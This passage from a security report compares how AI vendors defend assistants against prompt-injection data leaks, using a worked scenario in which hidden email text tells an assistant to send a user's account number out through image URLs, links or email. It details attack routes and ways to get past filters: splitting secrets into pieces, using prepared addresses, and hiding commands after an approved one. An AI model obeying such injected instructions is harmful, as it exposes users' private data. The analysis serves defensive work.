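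| Known-bad filter | Google (Gemini) | Links | Safe Browsing | Very little | Checkmarx reported a one-click link leak, which Google declined to fix |
| Provenance check | Google (links), Anthropic (page fetches), Glean (links) | As listed for each vendor | A record of where the address appeared | Addresses the model builds itself, such as a filled-in map link | A website led Claude through ready-made links, one letter at a time |
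| Public-index check | OpenAI | Images and page fetches; other links bring up a warning | OpenAI's crawler, then the user | Automatic opening of personal or very new pages | ChatGPT's code environment leaked data through DNS lookups, which the check doesn't examine |
| Confirmation prompt | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Zapier | Mostly tool calls | The user | Time, and work done while the user is away | Copilot Cowork didn't ask before messaging its own user, and the message leaked data |
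| Features switched off | OpenAI (Lockdown Mode) | Live browsing, web images, Deep Research and agent mode, among others | The user or administrator who turns the mode on | The features themselves | No known demonstration; OpenAI warns that enabled apps may still leak data |

The known-bad filter disrupts users least but also blocks the least, while switching features off disrupts and blocks the most. The provenance and public-index checks are harder to rank because they block different links. For example, they treat a personal link in an ordinary email differently.

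### The same email under each fix

Suppose Dana asks her assistant to summarise this morning's email and include the link for tracking a parcel. The courier's message contains that link, `courier/track/7QX2M9`, which is unique to her parcel. Another message, from an attacker, contains hidden text telling the assistant to find Dana's account number, 6120847395, and send it to the attacker by any available route: in the address of an image, in a link labelled "View invoice", by opening a page, or by email. Assume that the model obeys and that the product has only one fix at a time.

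**No external images.** The image doesn't load, so the attacker receives nothing from it. Dana sees her summary, the tracking link and an invoice link she didn't ask for. If she clicks the invoice link, the attacker receives all ten digits. If the assistant can open pages, it can send the digits without her clicking.

A **domain allowlist** that covers links as well as images, as Salesforce's does, removes the attacker's addresses. It also replaces Dana's tracking link with a placeholder until an administrator adds the courier's domain, and the same happens with each new courier. Some senders route their links through a mailing company's click counter, so the administrator has to trust a domain that the mailing company's other customers also use. If the list includes a domain where strangers can create forms, the attacker can still collect the whole number, and Dana sees at most a broken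 picture.

**A known-bad filter** lets the tracking link through because it is harmless, and the attacker's address because the attacker registered the domain only last week. The attacker receives the number as soon as the image loads. In Gemini, which also blocks outside images, the attacker would have to wait for a click. Dana sees an ordinary summary with two working links.

**Provenance check.** The tracking link appears word for word in the courier's message, so Google's rule keeps it and Dana gets what she asked for. The model itself added the account number to the attacker's addresses, so they match no source and the check rejects them. As with her door code, an attacker could still use a list of ready-made addresses to spell out the number, but each click would leak only one digit.

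Anthropic's rule gives a different result because it covers fetching and, in the Claude app, an email doesn't count as a source of links Claude may open. If Dana asks when the parcel will arrive, Claude can't open the courier's page until she pastes the link into the chat.

**Public-index check.** ChatGPT doesn't open the tracking address or the attacker's address by itself, because OpenAI's crawler has recorded neither. The attacker receives nothing automatically unless they have enough indexed pages to spell out the number.

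If Dana clicks either link, she gets the same warning about an unverified address. When something looks wrong, OpenAI suggests not opening the link and asking ChatGPT for another source or a summary. That works for a news article, but nobody else publishes the position of Dana's parcel, so she has to compare the addresses, and an encoded account number looks much like a tracking code. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) notes that agent interfaces typically shorten the addresses they display, which can hide the encoded data.

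**Confirmation prompt.** Here the attacker's best route is to have the assistant email the number. Dana will probably refuse if the prompt shows the recipient and the digits, but if it doesn't, she may well approve and the attacker will receive the whole number. Her summary and tracking link are unaffected. The prompt doesn't protect her from the image or the invoice link unless the product requires confirmation for those too.

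**Features switched off.** Under OpenAI's June 2026 rule for personal accounts, Dana would get her summary only if OpenAI had already copied her mail. ChatGPT couldn't load the image, open the attacker's page or send the email, so the attacker would receive nothing unless Dana clicked the invoice link and went past any warning. ChatGPT also couldn't tell her where the parcel is, because OpenAI has no stored copy of a page that exists only for her.

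Of the seven mitigations, only Google's provenance check gives Dana a working link and the attacker nothing without requiring her or an administrator to judge an address or an action.

### Links made for one person

Password reset links and signed download links (addresses containing a code that proves permission to fetch a file) are difficult for the same reason as parcel links. A company makes each one for a single person, so a crawler has usually not recorded it. The address is also private, because anyone who has it can reset the password or download the file. An assistant has to show such a link to its user without sending it to anybody else.

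OpenAI's check treats every non-public address as a possible leak, so it also flags many harmless ones. The courier wrote Dana's tracking address before her assistant read any of her mail, so if she opens it, the courier learns only that somebody opened it. ChatGPT's warning about that link is a false alarm as far as leaks are concerned. Each false alarm makes Dana a little less likely to read the warning on the invoice link.

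A public address can contain private data too. Some security scanners publish the addresses they check, including private links, and *The Silent Spill* (2026) studies sensitive data in public collections of addresses. If OpenAI's crawler recorded a private link, ChatGPT could open it without asking. This would reveal little to an attacker, who could already have found the address, but it means an index of public addresses may contain personal ones.

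The provenance check handles personal links well as long as the assistant only displays them, but opening them is riskier. Many reset links work only once, so an assistant that opened one to describe the page could use it up before the user clicked it. Opening a login or payment approval link could do more damage, because on some sites that is enough to approve the request. All of these links would pass the check, since the model didn't write their addresses. An assistant could reasonably show every link that passes without opening any of them by itself.

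Lan and colleagues propose a check that uses the origin of text in the opposite way. The system would mark everything from an outside page as tainted and pass the mark on to any tool request that the page influenced. Before a tainted request left, the system would block it, ask the user or record it for later review. Even a harmless-looking four-character piece of a secret would carry the mark. In email, this would catch an attacker's list of ready-made addresses, which Google's check passes. It would also catch Dana's tracking link if the assistant tried to open it, because the courier is also an outsider.

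### Rules in code against warnings in the prompt

Lan and colleagues also tested defences directly, and judged each attack by whether a request reached their own collection server. They hid instructions in a web page's title, description, body or link text. The agent opened the page either directly or through redirects, and the instructions told it to send a secret either whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

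A request reached the server in 238 of 240 runs when the agent had to send the secret whole, and in 185 of 240 when it had to split the secret. Both counts are calculated from the rates the study gives for each combination. Splitting made the attack less reliable because the model had to keep track of the pieces over several requests.

Splitting also made each request less revealing. In the study, the share of runs in which the first outgoing request contained recognisable sensitive data fell by 73%, from 96.7% to 26.3%. The exact figures need some caution, because the study gives a share of only 15.8% for the first three requests together. By its own definition, that share can't be lower than the share for the first request alone.

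To compare defences, the researchers used one simple version of the attack, with instructions in the page's body and the secret sent whole.

| Defence | Runs in which a request reached the attacker, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Tags marking outside text as untrusted | 30 |
| System prompt telling the model to ignore instructions in web content | 20 |
| Tags and system prompt together | 17 |
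| Allowlist of four domains | 0 |
| "Redirect detection" | 0 |
| Keyword filter on addresses | 0 |
| Filter for random-looking values | 0 |

The rules in code did much better than the warnings in the prompt, but the zeros are weaker evidence than they look. The allowlist was certain to succeed because the researchers deliberately chose an attacker's domain that was not on it. They acknowledge that a real attacker could use an open redirect or a compromised site on the list. Their "redirect detection" blocks numeric addresses, certain domain endings such as `.xyz`, and paths containing words such as "steal" or "collect", but it doesn't follow redirects. The study's example attack address has "collect" in its path.

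With the filter for random-looking values switched on, the agent made no attempts to send anything, so the filter had nothing to block. The filter inspects finished requests, so it shouldn't affect whether the model writes one. The difference probably comes from something else in the setup or from how the study counted attempts.

Dana's account number would get past every filter in the table except the allowlist. Suppose the attacker's address is `attackers-server/logo.png?ref=6120847395`, with an ordinary domain ending. The address contains none of the forbidden words. The last filter blocks only values that are longer than ten characters and have a Shannon entropy, a measure of how varied the characters are, above 4 bits. The account number has exactly ten characters, and its entropy can't exceed log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

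The same filters would block many of the personal links that Dana needs. Password reset addresses often contain the word "token", which is on the keyword list. The list also includes "auth", so a filter that matches parts of words would block any address containing "author", as on many news sites. Many signed download links contain a signature of about 43 random letters, digits and symbols, which typically scores around 4.8 bits and would fail the entropy test. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* also predicts many false alarms from filters that look for encoded values, since ordinary applications routinely encode values in addresses.

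Warnings in the prompt did better in *NetInjectBench* (2026), which tested agents that manage computer networks, using three models. Undefended agents took an unsafe action in 82.5% of cases. A safety prompt reduced this to 25.6%, and Spotlighting, the technique Microsoft uses to mark outside text, reduced it to 18.3%. A second model pass to remove untrusted material reduced it to 10%. A rule in code that required authorisation from trusted records reduced it to zero, but that holds only if attackers can't alter the records. The test measured unsafe actions, not leaks, and used different models from Lan and colleagues, so the percentages aren't comparable. In both experiments, though, a substantial share of attacks still worked against the prompt defences.

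### Measured costs to users

In their accounts of these defences, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft don't give figures for how often a link rule blocks something the user wanted. Gavish reports that hardening Gemini reduced successful attacks without making the model less efficient at routine work, but publishes no numbers for either claim. Anthropic has published detailed figures on permission prompts in Claude Code, but these don't show how often its address rule stops Claude from opening a page the user wanted. All of these companies could count how many links requested by users are blocked or put behind a warning.

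*Agent-Sentry* (2026) tests a similar system, which checks each action an agent proposes, including where the values in it came from. A trained classifier makes most of the decisions and passes on unclear ones, so a language model makes only 3.1% of all decisions. The system blocked 96.8% of attacks while preserving 96.4% of legitimate use.

The loss of legitimate use varied by type of work. Agents for banking, travel, Slack and similar tasks kept 97.0% to 99.4% of legitimate use, but those for GitHub and shopping kept only 91.8% to 93.7%, a loss of roughly one legitimate action in every 12 to 16. GitHub and shopping agents often need values that, like Dana's tracking link, come from text strangers wrote, such as a bug report or a product listing. The system couldn't always distinguish these values from injected ones.

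Replacing the classifier with fixed rules reduced legitimate use to 89.3%, about three times the loss with the classifier, and blocked slightly fewer attacks (95.3%). Fixed rules are therefore not necessarily safer for deciding whether a value from outside is legitimate. They work best when the condition is exact, such as whether an address appears in a given source.

*LivePI* (2026) reports a much smaller effect on ordinary tasks. Its two-layer defence for the OpenClaw agent stopped every attack in the benchmark and added little friction across 123 ordinary tasks. However, the paper notes that the rules covered high-risk tools such as the command line and network access, and that many tools used in the ordinary tasks fell outside them. The test therefore can't show how much friction covering every tool would add.

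How much a domain allowlist limits an assistant depends on the assistant's job. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) recommends strict lists and gives the example of an agent that copies customer records into Salesforce. That agent needs to reach only two sites, so the list barely limits it. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* argues that the same restriction would severely limit assistants that search widely for answers, though it doesn't measure the effect. Dana's assistant is closer to the second kind, because her mail can contain links from any company she deals with.

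### Recurring causes of failure

Most of the documented leaks came from one of four mistakes, and each kind of mistake affected several vendors.

Some mitigations failed because the checking code and the program that acted on the text interpreted the same characters differently. In EchoLeak, Microsoft's link filter missed reference-style links. In SearchLeak and GitLab Duo, the browser acted on HTML before the page had finished processing the answer.

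Confirmation prompts can fail this way too. Google's coding tool Gemini CLI let users "always allow" a harmless search command. According to SC Media, the attack put such a command first, then a run of blank spaces, then the commands that sent out the data. The approval covered the whole line, and the user never saw the rest. The reliable fix is to check exactly what the browser or computer will execute, after any conversion and before it runs.

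Data can still leak through a client that the vendor hasn't protected. OpenAI protected the ChatGPT website before its phone and Mac apps, Anthropic fixed Claude's iPhone app 17 months after Rehberger's first report, and Grok leaked data in X's iPhone app but not on the web. By August 2025, according to Embrace The Red, Rehberger could no longer see ChatGPT's url_safe check in the browser. OpenAI may have moved the check to its servers, as he had recommended.

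Companies can also leave a whole product unprotected. Google had already stopped showing external images in Gemini's ordinary answers, but SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* describes an attack on Gemini Enterprise that began when an employee ran a routine search.

Link previews in messaging apps let a link leak data without a click, and the assistant's vendor doesn't control those apps. A vendor that treats one-click leaks as minor therefore accepts zero-click leaks wherever its assistant posts into such an app.

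**An over-trusted domain** is the most common of the four. It let data out of Bard through Apps Script, Superhuman through a Google form, ChatGPT through Microsoft's cloud storage, Copilot through Teams and Bing, and Claude Cowork through Anthropic's own API. Google made a similar mistake in Colab, which didn't show its link-confirmation page for links to Google's own domains.

Companies that run large platforms are especially exposed because they tend to trust their own domains, where the public can also store data. Checking the full address, or the account that will receive the data, would have stopped most of these leaks. It would not have stopped those that used fixed addresses an attacker had prepared in advance, like the Bing tracking links used against ChatGPT, because such addresses can appear unchanged in a trusted source.

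**A new tool can fall outside existing protections.** Google secured images and links in Gemini's answers before it secured the browsing tool. ChatGPT's Deep Research and Copilot's page fetch had similar gaps, and the network rules for Claude's Managed Agents didn't cover web fetch until October 2026.

Sending every request from the vendor's servers through one checkpoint would prevent much of this, because the rule would then cover new tools by default. But requests from a browser, phone app or messaging service don't pass through that checkpoint, so the vendor also has to check each answer before sending it.

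ZombieAgent and the coffee shop attack on Claude don't fit any of these categories, because ChatGPT and Claude opened only addresses that their rules allowed. OpenAI and Anthropic had to narrow the set of permitted addresses, which is also why ChatGPT and Claude won't open Dana's tracking link by themselves.
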